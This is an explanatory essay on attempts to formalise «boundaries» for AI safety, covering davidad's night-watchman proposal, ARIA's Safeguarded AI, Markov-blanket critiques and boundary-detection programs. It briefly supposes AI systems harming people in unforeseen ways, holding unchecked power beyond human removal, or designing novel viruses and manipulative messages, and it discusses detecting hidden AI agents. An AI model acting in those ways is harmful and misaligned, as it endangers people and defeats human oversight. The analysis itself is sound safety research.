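Davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that people can find a set of rules which they understand and which would make existential safety very likely. Existential safety means avoiding human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and "deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions. Each rule gives a possible future a score of zero if the future fully respects the rule, and a negative score otherwise. The hypothesis also requires that accessible technology can keep all the scores near zero. Davidad finds it plausible that a suitable property, Q, lies between two extremes:

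everything humanity would endorse on full reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ not killing everyone.

He thinks the gap between the extremes is vast, so Q doesn't have to capture much of ethics. He compares this to protecting your ears, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. The analogy is helpful but favors the hypothesis, because we know how loud noise damages an ear and can measure it with one number. A capable AI system might find ways of harming people that its designers have never considered.

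Davidad's main example of what the rules leave out is cancer. He says the plan probably couldn't ensure that people don't die of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket, and intervening there would conflict with preserving the boundary. It could ensure that they don't die of violence or pandemics, which come from outside. But some cancers also have an outside cause, such as a virus that infected the person years earlier. A rule could count that infection as a violation and still not cover the tumour.

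The pandemic example also requires an AI system to do more than avoid violating boundaries itself, because a natural virus could still kill millions. A footnote to davidad's post suggests how his plan would handle this. While the system is building its infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions would count towards the scores. After that, the scores would presumably also fall when a virus or another person violated somebody's boundary, so the system would have to guard boundaries as well as respect them.

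One commenter argued that no finite list of rules could ensure existential safety, and that the rule "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia. The commenter agreed that boundaries are an important concept and that mathematicians could probably formalise them, but thought it was easy to find cases where crossing one is right, such as killing Hitler in 1940. The person who replied suggested that the theory might have to minimise the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

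The commenter didn't describe the dystopia, but in one example, an AI system might supply everyone with food, clean water and a pleasant flat, and run everything else itself without consulting anybody. It could do this without piercing any membranes. Davidad's positive goals don't rule this outcome out, even though they include enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

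His plan does have two safeguards. The elicitors should notice such futures and prompt people to add a rule, although this works only if people can tell from a description what is wrong with a future. The time limit should also stop a bad arrangement from becoming permanent. Davidad regards the plan as a stopgap, and accepts that AI systems will eventually need a fuller grasp of human values. Kolly and Segerie report that he hopes to find rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. His original post also considers a limit of some decades, and Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for that long could be risky.

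### The surgeon's knife

If a woman asks a surgeon to remove a tumour, the cut counts as piercing her boundary, just as a stabbing would. A system that guards boundaries without accounting for consent would have to stop both the surgery and the stabbing. According to davidad, the patient and the surgeon could do nothing to prevent an "overzealous boundary-protector" from intervening.

Surgery is also a problem for the first arrow in davidad's chain. If everything humanity would endorse implies Q, then an ethically perfect future must satisfy Q. But such a future surely includes some operations, so Q can't be a flat ban on piercing. Such a ban might still keep humanity alive, as the second arrow requires, but it would also stop treatment that many people need.

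Critch's boundary protocols are meant to solve this problem. With a protocol, the woman could open her boundary to this surgeon for this purpose and keep it closed to everyone else. Davidad wrote in February 2024 that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be "strictly superior" to his own version of boundaries. But he didn't see how to fill in the mathematical details, and hoped Critch would write down some indications of how to do it at a workshop that month.

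One could easily add a variable to the model that is 1 if the patient has consented and 0 if she hasn't, and ignore piercing when it is 1, but it is hard to decide what should set the variable to 1. Critch's paramecia open up as the DNA crosses, but a patient under general anaesthetic isn't deciding anything when the surgeon cuts. She gave her permission in an earlier conversation, and the evidence for it may be a signature on file. The protocol needs to specify whether the permission covers a second tumour found during surgery, what happens if she changes her mind on the way to theatre, and who can decide for someone who arrives unconscious. Hospitals have rules for all of this, but the rules come from law and medical ethics and aren't contained in a Markov blanket.

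Davidad wasn't satisfied with the mathematics of plain boundaries either. Critch's formulas use one clock for the whole world, which davidad called "clearly inadequate". He preferred to order events only by whether one could have influenced the other, so two events on opposite sides of the world might have no order. He thought Garrabrant's ideas about time were better still, but harder to turn into a definition.

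### Lines that people have to choose

Evan Miyazono, a workshop participant, commented on the dialogue that a human body may have a single intuitive boundary, but that somebody has to choose among several possible boundaries for property or a town's sovereignty. Culture, local law and custom constrain the choice, so the results vary wildly from place to place.

For example, an AI system planning a dam could draw a river town's boundary around the area the council governs, the land that floods when the river rises, or the district from which people commute to work. Each boundary might screen off some variables well. The council's legal boundary could be the worst Markov blanket of the three and still determine whose permission the builders need.

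Miyazono saw this as an advantage because designers could deploy a system that protects the boundaries the law already protects, without first working out which ones are objectively correct. But the system would also inherit the law's mistakes, including any rule that gives some people less protection than others.

Davidad guessed that boundaries that emerge without anyone choosing them might be enough for preserving life, but several of his hard cases concern life and the body. He asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries depend on metabolism continuing. He also asked how much of a toxin one person may give another, since everyone exhales carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol to friends. Even if a model can predict the effects of each dose, someone still has to decide how much is too much.

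### Nozick's night watchman

Philosophers have argued about similar rules for decades. One commenter encouraged Critch, davidad and others to read the libertarian tradition that includes Robert Nozick, as well as work on republican theories of freedom, "before trying to reinvent everything from scratch". Davidad had already taken the phrase "night watchman" from Nozick, who defended a minimal state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts.

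Lakin collected davidad's remarks on an AI version in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), where MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of something that works. In 2022 davidad had proposed an AI system, more powerful than any rival, that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and nothing more. Its utility would be the worst score that any citizen receives, either for boundary violations or for lack of basic natural resources. We can write this as

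U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ),

where bᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen i's boundary and negative otherwise, and rᵢ does the same for resources.

Suppose a gunman is about to kill Ben and Cara, and the watchman can stop him only by doing something to Ann, an innocent bystander. Everyone has enough resources. A death scores −100 and a broken arm scores −10.

| What the watchman does | Ann | Ben | Cara | Utility |
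|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Breaks Ann's arm and saves both | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Kills Ann and saves both | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The watchman will break Ann's arm to save the others. If killing her were the only way to save them, it would be indifferent between killing her and doing nothing. Nozick instead thought of rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent more violations elsewhere. A system that treats boundaries as such limits won't touch Ann, while one that treats them as a score to improve may. Lakin disagreed with davidad's idea of having an AI system minimise violations.

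Nozick also asked, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whether someone may cross another person's boundary without consent if he pays compensation, and how to treat actions that only risk a crossing. A plan that proves limits on probabilities needs an answer to the second question. For example, flying a plane over a village carries a tiny risk to everyone below, so a rule that allowed no risk would ban all flights.

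Republican theories raise a different problem, because they hold that you are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. An enslaved man isn't free even if his owner is kind and leaves him alone for life. A watchman could have the same kind of power over everybody without ever piercing anyone's membrane, and infiltration would stay at zero. Davidad conceded that a single serious failure of the watchman would be fatal. Time limits and human review would give people some control over it, but only if they could still remove a system that nobody else can overpower.

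### The two workshops of 2024

Lakin helped run two workshops on boundaries, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave him $40,000 for these and related projects. Davidad, Critch, Garrabrant and ten others met at the first, on 10–12 February 2024, to discuss what they might want from the concept. Davidad couldn't attend the second, held in Berkeley in April for mathematicians, many of them specialists in category theory, which studies how structures relate and combine.

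Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes how a small group of mathematicians listed the key words and symbols from Nathaniel Virgo's talk on control theory and found that each person had been translating them into a different branch of mathematics. The participant who wrote the account had wanted to negotiate the meanings of "boundary" and "boundary violation", but the group was still working out what "system" and "dynamics" meant.

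In the group's proposed definitions, an interface is a type, which we can think of as a list of sockets, and a system is anything that fits behind a given interface. An interaction is a way of wiring several interfaces into one. For example, wiring a thermostat to a heater makes a heating system that takes in the room's temperature and gives out heat, with the connecting wire hidden inside.

These definitions are good for building large models out of small ones, as davidad's plan requires. They are less helpful for finding a person's boundary, because they give every system an interface from the start. Critch wanted to detect boundaries in the way information flows, but here a modeller has to declare them. The group still lacked definitions of time, state space and what it means to be part of a system, and its proposals didn't include a formal boundary protocol.

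After moderating the second workshop, Miyazono distinguished two kinds of boundary. Some separate an agent's body from its surroundings. Others, which might be better called "margins", separate conditions in which the agent does well from conditions in which it doesn't. A man who falls into a freezing lake has intact skin but is far outside his margins. Davidad's prohibitions mostly concern bodies, while his goals for food, water and air concern margins.

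### What happened to boundaries at ARIA

Davidad took his plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, which has put £59 million behind it. The programme's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), keeps the world-model, the specification and the proof. Its example of a specification looks like this in words:

P(the AI system's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

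Suppose engineers simulate a power grid through a million possible winters. Without AI control, blackouts injure somebody in 500 of them. With AI control, the number falls to 300, but in 40 of those winters blackouts injure someone who would have been unharmed without it. The formula counts only those 40, or 1 in 25,000, so the controller passes. If there were 150 such winters, the controller would fail, even though it would still have reduced the number of winters with injuries.

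Like a boundary rule, the formula protects each person separately, and benefits to others can't cancel out a harm. But it leaves the definition of "harm" to the people who write each specification. For a power grid, they can list injuries from blackouts without a general theory of where a person begins and ends.

ARIA has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the leading AI models had become more capable than he expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay a team to develop specialised AI for it. It would instead build better tools for mathematical assurance, which he hoped to demonstrate on a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised thesis by Ammann, who succeeded davidad as programme director, adds that international agreement on davidad's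 kind of safety check had become less likely. The thesis still proposes to limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but it does not use «boundaries» in Critch's sense.

By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed davidad as a technical advisor and described eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, including work on containing AI agents. Firewalls were among Critch's original examples of boundaries, so in one sense the programme still works on them. But an administrator has already specified what a firewall should let through, so the researchers don't have to work that out, which is the hardest part of protecting a person. Davidad doesn't mention «boundaries» in the 2025 interview, and it isn't clear from ARIA's pages whether he has given up on the idea or only left it out of a programme that doesn't need it.

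## Whether a Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves

A Markov blanket is usually a fixed list of variables, but agents such as yeast cells and people move around. In November 2023 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument, credited to Sam Eisenstat, that blankets are therefore the wrong tool for marking the edge of an agent. He was thinking mainly of Critch, but the argument would also apply to Friston.

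The argument starts from a model of the world with a variable for every small region of space at every moment. If an agent stays still, or moves at a steady speed in a known direction, we can draw a blanket in advance around the regions it will pass through. We can't do this if its path depends on what it meets on the way. This is a problem for nearly everything we would call an agent, because nearly all agents respond to their surroundings.

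### A grasshopper in a row of cells

Lakin retells the argument with a grasshopper in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. Suppose the grasshopper lives in a row of five cells and starts in cell 3. At time 0 a shadow falls on cell 1 or cell 5, with equal probability, and the grasshopper jumps one cell in the opposite direction. At time 1 it is in cell 4 if the shadow fell on cell 1, and in cell 2 if the shadow fell on cell 5.

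This model has ten variables, one for each cell at each of the two times. A set that contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else must include cell 3 at time 0. It must also leave out cells 1, 3 and 5 at time 1, because the grasshopper is never there. That leaves four possible sets:

| Cells included at time 1 | If it jumps left | If it jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Misses the grasshopper | Misses the grasshopper |
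| Cell 2 | Correct | Contains air, misses the grasshopper |
| Cell 4 | Contains air, misses the grasshopper | Correct |
| Both | Contains the grasshopper and a cell of air | Contains the grasshopper and a cell of air |

None of the four is correct in both cases, and the problem gets worse the more times the grasshopper jumps. After 100 jumps along a long row, it could be in any of 101 cells, so a set guaranteed to contain it would include 100 cells of air at that moment.

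Demski calls it a mathematical error to wait until the grasshopper has jumped before deciding where to draw the blanket, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability model before anyone learns the value of any variable. Once we know every value, he adds, any set of variables is a blanket, since there is nothing left to learn.

We could let the blanket include air and draw it around everywhere the agent might go. That may work for a grasshopper in a jar, but most of the world's cities are within two days' travel for a woman with a passport, so a blanket around all her possible locations would also contain most of the world's other people.

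Martin Biehl had reached a similar conclusion six years earlier. His thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), argues that a definition of agents must allow the same agent to turn out differently in different histories. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) therefore describes agents by patterns, which specify both a set of cells and what those cells contain. "Grasshopper in cell 3, then in cell 2" is one pattern, and "grasshopper in cell 3, then in cell 4" is another. In the history where it occurs, each pattern covers the grasshopper and nothing else. But this approach needs a list of the patterns that count as entities, and Biehl and Polani leave that to a separate criterion.

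Biehl and Polani distinguish actions that change only what an entity's cells contain from "extent actions", which change the cells it occupies. This grasshopper's jump is neither, because an action requires that the grasshopper could do something else in exactly the same surroundings, and here the shadow determines which way it jumps. The side the shadow falls on counts as something the grasshopper perceives. If hunger determined the direction instead, the jump would be an extent action. Biehl and Polani note that nobody had yet worked out how to apply information theory to extent actions, so their approach doesn't immediately provide a version of infiltration for things that move.

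### Skin temperature, wherever the skin is

John Wentworth replied that Demski was using too narrow an idea of a blanket. A structural blanket is a set of nodes in a graph that separates the nodes on one side from those on the other. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent once we know its value. We can calculate this variable from many nodes at once, so it doesn't have to be a node itself.

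Demski's examples were the temperature of a person's skin and the light falling on it. As the person walks around, these variables depend on different regions of space, but they always describe the same skin. For the grasshopper, let G be the number of the cell it is in, and let S be "left" or "right" depending on which side of G the shadow falls. Anyone who knows S can predict the next jump perfectly, wherever the grasshopper is, and learning the shadow's exact cell would not improve the prediction.

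Critch's definition already allows such variables. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the four parts of the world as functions of the world's complete state, so the atoms they describe can change from one moment to the next. A commenter pointed this out, and Demski thought it would turn out to be equivalent to Wentworth's suggestion. He added a note to his post saying he had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Lakin then removed the criticism from one of his own posts. Three other researchers had told him they strongly disagreed with it.

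Critch doesn't discuss which of his four parts would contain the agent's position if the variables could move. The parts must account for everything in the world, so position has to belong to one of them. If it belongs to the viscera, a gust of wind that blows the grasshopper sideways counts as infiltration. So does a bus driver's sudden turn, even though the passengers agreed to ride. If position belongs to the environment, neither counts as infiltration, but neither does kidnapping a woman in her sleep, provided the kidnapper doesn't disturb what goes on in her body. Assigning position to the environment seems better for describing an agent, but then a limit on infiltration isn't enough to rule out kidnapping.

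### Finding the agent first

Wentworth had expected more resistance to his reply, so he raised an objection himself. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which variables, or functions of them, form its blanket. He still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but he concluded that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about the agent's location.

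Demski found this confusing. He answered that you can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a Markov blanket without knowing where the skin is.

Demski and Wentworth seem to have had different kinds of knowledge in mind. As Demski says, we can define G without knowing that the grasshopper is in cell 4. But we do need a rule that finds the grasshopper in any state of the row, which supports Wentworth's worry. The rule is trivial in the toy world, where "grasshopper" is one of the values a cell can have. In a model made of atoms, the rule would have to separate the grasshopper's atoms from all the others, which is what the blanket was supposed to do. Demski made a similar point in the original post, that anyone who can build a model with one node for each moment of an agent's life has already found the agent.

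Even a complete description of an agent may not be enough to find it. Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, uses Critch's letters to try to divide the Game of Life into a glider and its surroundings. A glider cycles through several shapes as it moves diagonally across the board. Biehl shows a board with two gliders, one of which has the shape and position that the other will have seventeen steps later. Both are possible states of the same glider, so no function of the present board can pick out a unique state for it.

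Two identical robots on the same route through a warehouse would cause a similar problem. Given only a snapshot and a description of the robot, "the robot's battery level" could refer to either one. The natural solution is to follow one robot from the moment it leaves its charger, but Critch's variables depend only on the present state of the world, so that state would have to include a record of which robot was which.

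Biehl also argues that the division into glider and surroundings should begin when the glider appears and end when it breaks up, whereas Critch's division has no beginning or end. This matters for safety proofs because people and AI systems also come into existence, change and disappear. Biehl, who took part in the April 2024 workshop for mathematicians, thinks existing methods for changing how systems are wired together over time might describe one system moving through another. He thinks systems that appear, grow or copy themselves need further research.

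One participant in the discussion of Demski's post proposed recognising an object by its behaviour. In this view, blankets can already move, because the nodes that belong to the object, the blanket and the environment can change over time. Every node in a network has a blanket, so having one doesn't make something an object. The proposal instead defines an object by the statistics of its blanket, meaning how the blanket's states are distributed over time.

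The participant also claimed that the overlap of several nodes' blankets is always a blanket. Demski gave a counterexample, a three-by-three grid whose arrows point right and down. The blankets of the top two corners share only the node between them, and that node doesn't separate the corners from the rest of the grid. But the main proposal doesn't depend on this claim. We could still recognise a grasshopper after a jump because it warms up in the sun and flees from shadows as it did before.

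Such a method should cope well with movement, but it could fail when somebody gets hurt. An injured grasshopper may stop jumping, and a woman knocked unconscious stops responding to speech. An AI system that recognised people only by the statistics of their boundaries could lose track of a victim when she needed protection.

### Which way the influence goes

According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. A blanket built from the nodes of a causal model inherits useful properties that a blanket made of arbitrary variables may lack. Demski guessed that the most important loss would be causal direction, because without a connection to a causal graph it is hard to tell which variables are Critch's perceptions and which are his actions.

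Setting a single cell to "empty" is a simple intervention, but setting the grasshopper's position, G, to 4 means removing the grasshopper from one cell and putting it in another. There may be several ways to do that, such as lifting it gently or destroying it and creating a copy, and they may have different consequences.

A commenter suggested using a high-level causal model and a map from detailed states of the world to states of that model. Interventions on the detailed model must match interventions on the high-level one. Suppose the high-level model has a variable for a sleeping woman's skin temperature. A lamp and a hot-water bottle can both raise it by two degrees, so the model treats them as the same intervention and predicts the same results. If the lamp wakes her and the bottle doesn't, the model also needs a variable for light.

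This approach could restore the arrows that Critch needs, and it fits well with davidad's definition of piercing, which relies on the same kind of model. But the approach still requires locating the woman, because the map has to pick out her skin from all the atoms in the room.

### A glider and some bullets

Even if we know exactly where an agent is, we can't calculate infiltration without knowing how likely different histories of the world are. A researcher who posts as Dalcy argued in 2024 that this makes Critch's definition incomplete. Dalcy's example comes from Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which space, time and cell states are continuous. Chan (2018) reports more than 400 "species" of lifelike patterns in Lenia and describes them as resilient.

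Dalcy argues that a robust Lenia glider seems to have a boundary because we imagine various things happening to it, such as bullets flying at it, and expect it to stay mostly stable. Infiltration can capture this only if the histories we use to calculate it include some bullets.

Suppose instead that the world contains only the glider, moving in a random direction. So little happens that many ways of dividing up the world would probably show low infiltration, including ways that have nothing to do with the glider. Dalcy calls this "accidental boundary-ness". Adding bullets and other patterns should rule out most of the accidental boundaries, but somebody has to decide what to add. At the other extreme, precisely chosen starting conditions could make everything decay into noise, and then even the glider would have no lasting boundary.

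The coin world, in which the viscera normally copy the passive boundary but copy the present toss with probability q, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the coin is no longer fair and lands heads with probability p. If the last toss was heads, the viscera now show tails with probability q(1 − p), so the observer's uncertainty is H(q(1 − p)) before she sees the coin and (1 − p)H(q) on average afterwards. Doing the same for tails and averaging the two cases gives

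Infiltration = p H(q(1 − p)) + (1 − p) H(qp) − 2p(1 − p) H(q).

| How often the coin lands heads | Infiltration if q = 0.1 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.052 | 0.311 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.032 | 0.177 | 0.469 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each column, the boundary stays the same and only the coin's bias changes. When q = 1, the viscera copy the environment directly at every step, so the boundary never works. If the coin always lands heads, infiltration is still zero, as it would be for a perfect boundary. If the coin lands tails 1% of the time, infiltration is 0.081 bits, much less than the 0.311 bits for a fair coin and a boundary that works half the time.

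More generally, if we are certain of the world's entire history, infiltration is zero however we divide the world up. Demski mentioned the same fact about models in which we know every value.

Critch could reply that the formula is meant to use the world's true probabilities. If the coin really will always land heads, the leak makes no difference. Dalcy allows that there may be one correct distribution for the physical world, which different observers could discover. But past observations are a poor guide to that distribution if a powerful AI system is about to change the environment. For example, a town's water supply may have no protection against poison, but its records won't show this if nobody has ever tried to poison it.

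### Setting the coin by hand

Suppose the coin has always landed heads. An experimenter who can intervene doesn't have to wait for tails. She can turn the coin to tails for a single step while the passive boundary still shows heads, then let everything return to normal. Over 1,000 such tests, the viscera will switch to tails about 100 times if q = 0.1, about 500 times if q = 0.5, and every time if q = 1. Unlike infiltration, these results don't depend on how often the coin would have landed tails by itself.

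For this reason, Dalcy concluded that boundaries should ultimately be defined using interventions and Pearl's account of causality. Dalcy grants that Critch's definition is already causal in a trivial sense, because a distribution over complete histories includes everything nature might do to the system. When a commenter asked whether mutual information and causality are linked, Dalcy guessed that we would want separate measures for informational and causal separation.

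The experimenter can combine the two kinds of measure. If she sets the coin by tossing her own fair coin, Critch's formula again gives the values in the top row of the table. But she has now chosen the distribution herself, so she has to justify it. She might have tested only small disturbances, or disturbed the wrong thing.

Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't, then maps how the glider reacts to each one it survives. Nobody could list every possible disturbance to a person. Survival would also be a poor test of whether a person's boundary had held, since people survive most assaults, thefts and frauds.

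Dalcy suggests letting the stable mechanisms of the world determine the tests. If a Lenia world contains scarce food and a gun that fires in random directions, we should find out how the glider copes with hunger and bullets. We can ignore finely tuned disturbances that no mechanism would produce. Knowing the mechanisms also saves effort, because we then know which interventions to try.

This seems sensible for studying gliders or bacteria, but it is less reassuring when the danger is an AI system that could act as a new mechanism. Such a system might design a virus unlike any in nature, or write a message to exploit one reader's fears. A person's boundary could withstand everything that existing mechanisms produce and still fail against these. The testers would have to include disturbances that only a very capable system could cause, and they may not be able to think of them.

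Information flow is therefore more useful for testing a proposed boundary than for finding one. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that a Markov blanket can't mark the edge of an organism without further premises. Critch's version needs at least two, a rule for locating the organism and a range of disturbances to consider. If people agree on both, they can measure whether a boundary leaks and compare it with others. They could probably agree on how to locate a human body, even if they argued about the disturbances. For a company whose staff, offices and owners all change, they would first have to agree on what makes it the same company.

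## Programs that search data for boundaries

Critch's measure needs a rule for locating the organism, and several researchers have tried to get one from programs that search raw data for boundaries. These programs are good tests of a purely statistical criterion because nobody specifies in advance that the boundary should surround a person.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) accept the complaint that Markov blankets are too easy to find, and note that the number of possible blankets grows explosively with the number of parts in a system. They therefore add a second principle, parsimony. Their program searches for a way of dividing up the system that gives a simple and accurate description of how the whole system behaves.

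### How the labels move

The program receives measurements of many small elements, such as particles or points along a fuse. It assumes that three short lists of hidden numbers drive all the measurements: s for the surroundings, b for the boundary and z for the inside. At each step, a matrix and random noise turn the current values of these hidden numbers into the next ones.

| | s now | b now | z now |
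|---|---|---|---|
| s next | estimated | estimated | 0 |
| b next | estimated | estimated | estimated |
| z next | 0 | estimated | estimated |

The program estimates most of the matrix from the data, but two blocks are always zero. These zeros are the Markov blanket, since they let the surroundings and the inside affect each other only through the boundary.

Each element also has a label at each moment (S, B or Z), which determines which list drives its measurements. Labels can change, but not directly from S to Z or from Z to S. Here is how a flame might move along seven points of a fuse:

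| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | S | B | Z | B | S | S | S |
| Next moment | S | S | B | Z | B | S | S |

The flame has moved one point to the right, although the fuse hasn't moved. The program works out the labels separately for each history, so the boundary can follow an object whose path nobody knew beforehand, which a fixed list of variables can't do. But the time steps have to be short, because if the flame jumped two points at once, point 5 would change from S to Z, which the rule doesn't allow.

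To fit the model, the program starts with a guess, then alternates between using the current labels to estimate the hidden numbers and using the hidden numbers to improve the labels. It also keeps updating the matrix and its other settings. Beck and Ramstead run 50 rounds of this from at least ten starting points and keep the run with the best score. The score is higher for a better fit to the data and lower for greater complexity.

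### Four simulations

Beck and Ramstead tested the program on four simulated systems. For three of them, the best or most common results were as follows:

| System | Object | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls | The swinging balls | Balls at the moment of a collision |
| A burning fuse | The flame | The front and back of the burning zone |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that loops around two lobes | The point while it is on the left lobe | The point while it crosses between lobes |

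The program succeeded most clearly on the fuse. Critics had cited flames as something a Markov blanket couldn't describe, because a flame's matter keeps changing. After training on 200 simulated flames, the program could follow one along the fuse, and its labels for the flame disappeared when the flame went out. In some runs it instead labeled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but those runs scored lower.

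In one common solution for Newton's cradle, the boundary consists of the balls that are colliding, so most of the time no ball belongs to it. In another, the stationary balls are the boundary, a ball that swings out on the right is the object, and a ball that swings out on the left is the environment. The Lorenz system has only one moving point, so its boundary is a period of time rather than a place.

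These results also show that the method can't distinguish an inside from an outside. If we swap s and z, the pattern of zeros in the matrix stays the same. Critch's formulas have a similar symmetry, since swapping the viscera with the environment and the actions with the perceptions turns infiltration into exfiltration and vice versa. The formulas therefore apply equally well to a boundary around a woman and a boundary around everything except her. Only Critch's further requirement, that the system make decisions that keep it going, could explain why we should protect her side of the boundary.

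The fourth system was a simulated cell, in which a soup of particles forms a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and chose settings that favoured compact ones, hoping the program would separate the cell's parts. It found five objects: the initial soup, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching from one object to another.

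None of the five objects was the whole cell, and when the membrane grew whip-like arms, the program gave it a new label. That is reasonable for describing stages of development, but a rule for protecting the cell would have to treat it as the same cell before and after the change. A program like this might count a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes as two different objects.

Beck and Ramstead think good labels are useful for prediction and data compression, but they don't claim that their labels have any metaphysical significance. Labels that compress data well may not pick out the things we want to protect. For instance, the simplest good description of the positions of 50,000 people leaving a stadium might treat the crowd as a fluid rather than as individual people.

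They also warn that this version of the program can't be relied on for prediction. It treats the dynamics as linear, and its labels soon become uninformative when no new data come in. This would be a serious problem for a plan like davidad's, which has to check how an action would affect a person's boundary before an AI system takes that action.

### The boundary of a cup

The philosopher of technology Luca Possati has applied the method to product design. In *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), he points out that the original program finds whichever blanket the data best support, "without any guidance about what the discovered blanket should mean or do". A designer needs a surface that makes the cup work, and the data alone don't show what the cup is for.

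Possati therefore adds requirements, such as a target temperature for the outside of the cup. A penalty applies when the boundary's average measurements miss a target, so the program now has to balance fitting the data against meeting the requirements. In the simulations, a cup consists of 30 points from top to bottom, each with seven measurements, including temperature, heat flow and wall thickness.

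| Simulated data | Requirements | Points labelled as boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Double-walled cup, about 31°C outside | Espresso cup | 3 |
| The same data | Travel mug | 21 |
| Single-walled teacup, about 83°C outside | Outer target anywhere from 25°C to 76°C | 2 |
| The same data | Outer target of 80°C | 11 |
| Nearly identical measurements at every point | Espresso cup | 6 |
| The same data | Travel mug | 3 |

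In the teacup example, when the target is far below 83°C, adding points to the boundary increases the penalty, so the program keeps the boundary small. When the target is 80°C, it is close to the measurements, and the boundary can include many points. The cup's surface is the same in both cases, and the designer has changed only the target.

Possati presents these simulations as an illustration of the theory, not an empirical test. They are also a weak test of the informational concept, because when the program sorts the points, it doesn't check whether the ones it calls the boundary separate the inside from the outside. It sorts them by comparing their average measurements with the average for each label and with the requirements.

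Still, the study is a useful warning for anyone who hopes to find people by adding requirements to a blanket search, because those requirements may largely determine the results, especially when the data are ambiguous. Possati also describes the cup as inert. It has a blanket but no active states, so having a blanket doesn't distinguish things that act from things that don't.

### Zarncke's search for agents

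Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* looks specifically for agents. Zarncke worries that our intuitions could miss a powerful agent that has no single body, so he wants a method that works on unlabelled data and assumes no agents in advance. His program has five steps:

1. Keep the variables that are active enough to analyse.
2. Sort them into groups, so that variables which share a lot of information end up together.
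3. Test whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small amount of leftover mutual information, ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce the number of groups and go back to step 2.
5. Classify the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal, and everything else as external.

The tolerance ε is necessary because real agents leak, but it also affects how many agents the program finds. Suppose two robots each have an internal switch. Given the present state of the first robot, each switch is equally likely to be on or off at the next step. If the switches match 60% of the time, they share 0.03 bits of information, and if they match 75% of the time, they share 0.19 bits. If ε is 0.1, the program counts the robots as two agents in the first case, but in the second case they fail the test and may be counted as one.

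Reducing the number of groups can always make the test succeed eventually, because a single group that contains everything has nothing outside it to share information with.

Zarncke tried the program on simulated agents with simple rules and a shared environment. It quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources into one. He thinks this makes sense, because they weren't causally independent. But it would be dangerous in a rule for protecting people, since a husband and wife interact all the time. If the program drew one boundary around the couple, any violence by him towards her would happen inside it and wouldn't count as infiltration.

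Separate solar panels also counted as one agent, because they all responded to sunlight in exactly the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. But if we covered one panel with a blanket, the others would keep producing electricity. The program can't detect this from data in which the panels always behave alike.

A third problem was that the program tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. Zarncke rewrote his simulated agents so that they had no rare changes, and says a practical version should flag such variables. In people, the rare changes can matter most. A woman's allergy to penicillin might not show up in years of data, but an AI system that gave her medicine would need to account for it.

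Zarncke acknowledges that the program doesn't yet find agents in real-world data, that an overlooked common cause can put a boundary in the wrong place, and that we can't observe the insides of people in enough detail. He is more hopeful about AI systems, because their developers may have access to the internals. The method also seems better suited to finding hidden AI agents than to protecting people. Zarncke says it is more dangerous to overlook an agent than to detect one that isn't there, and a false alarm about an AI agent may lead only to an investigation.

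The Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke* lists the project, which aims to help regulators detect agents without relying on what their designers say, under 2026 but gives no results. In *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, Zarncke (2026) asks whether a market might be an agent. He proposes to test whether it persists and adapts, whether its past affects its behaviour in ways that no single participant accounts for, whether it responds differently to different interventions, and whether it recovers from disruption.

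Markets do seem to resist interference. If a government caps prices, people may queue, pay bribes or accept worse goods instead. But Zarncke isn't sure whether markets count as agents, and one commenter thought market behaviour was only the sum of what many individuals do. If markets did count, a rule that protected every agent's boundary might have to treat a price cap as an attack.

### Choosing a scale

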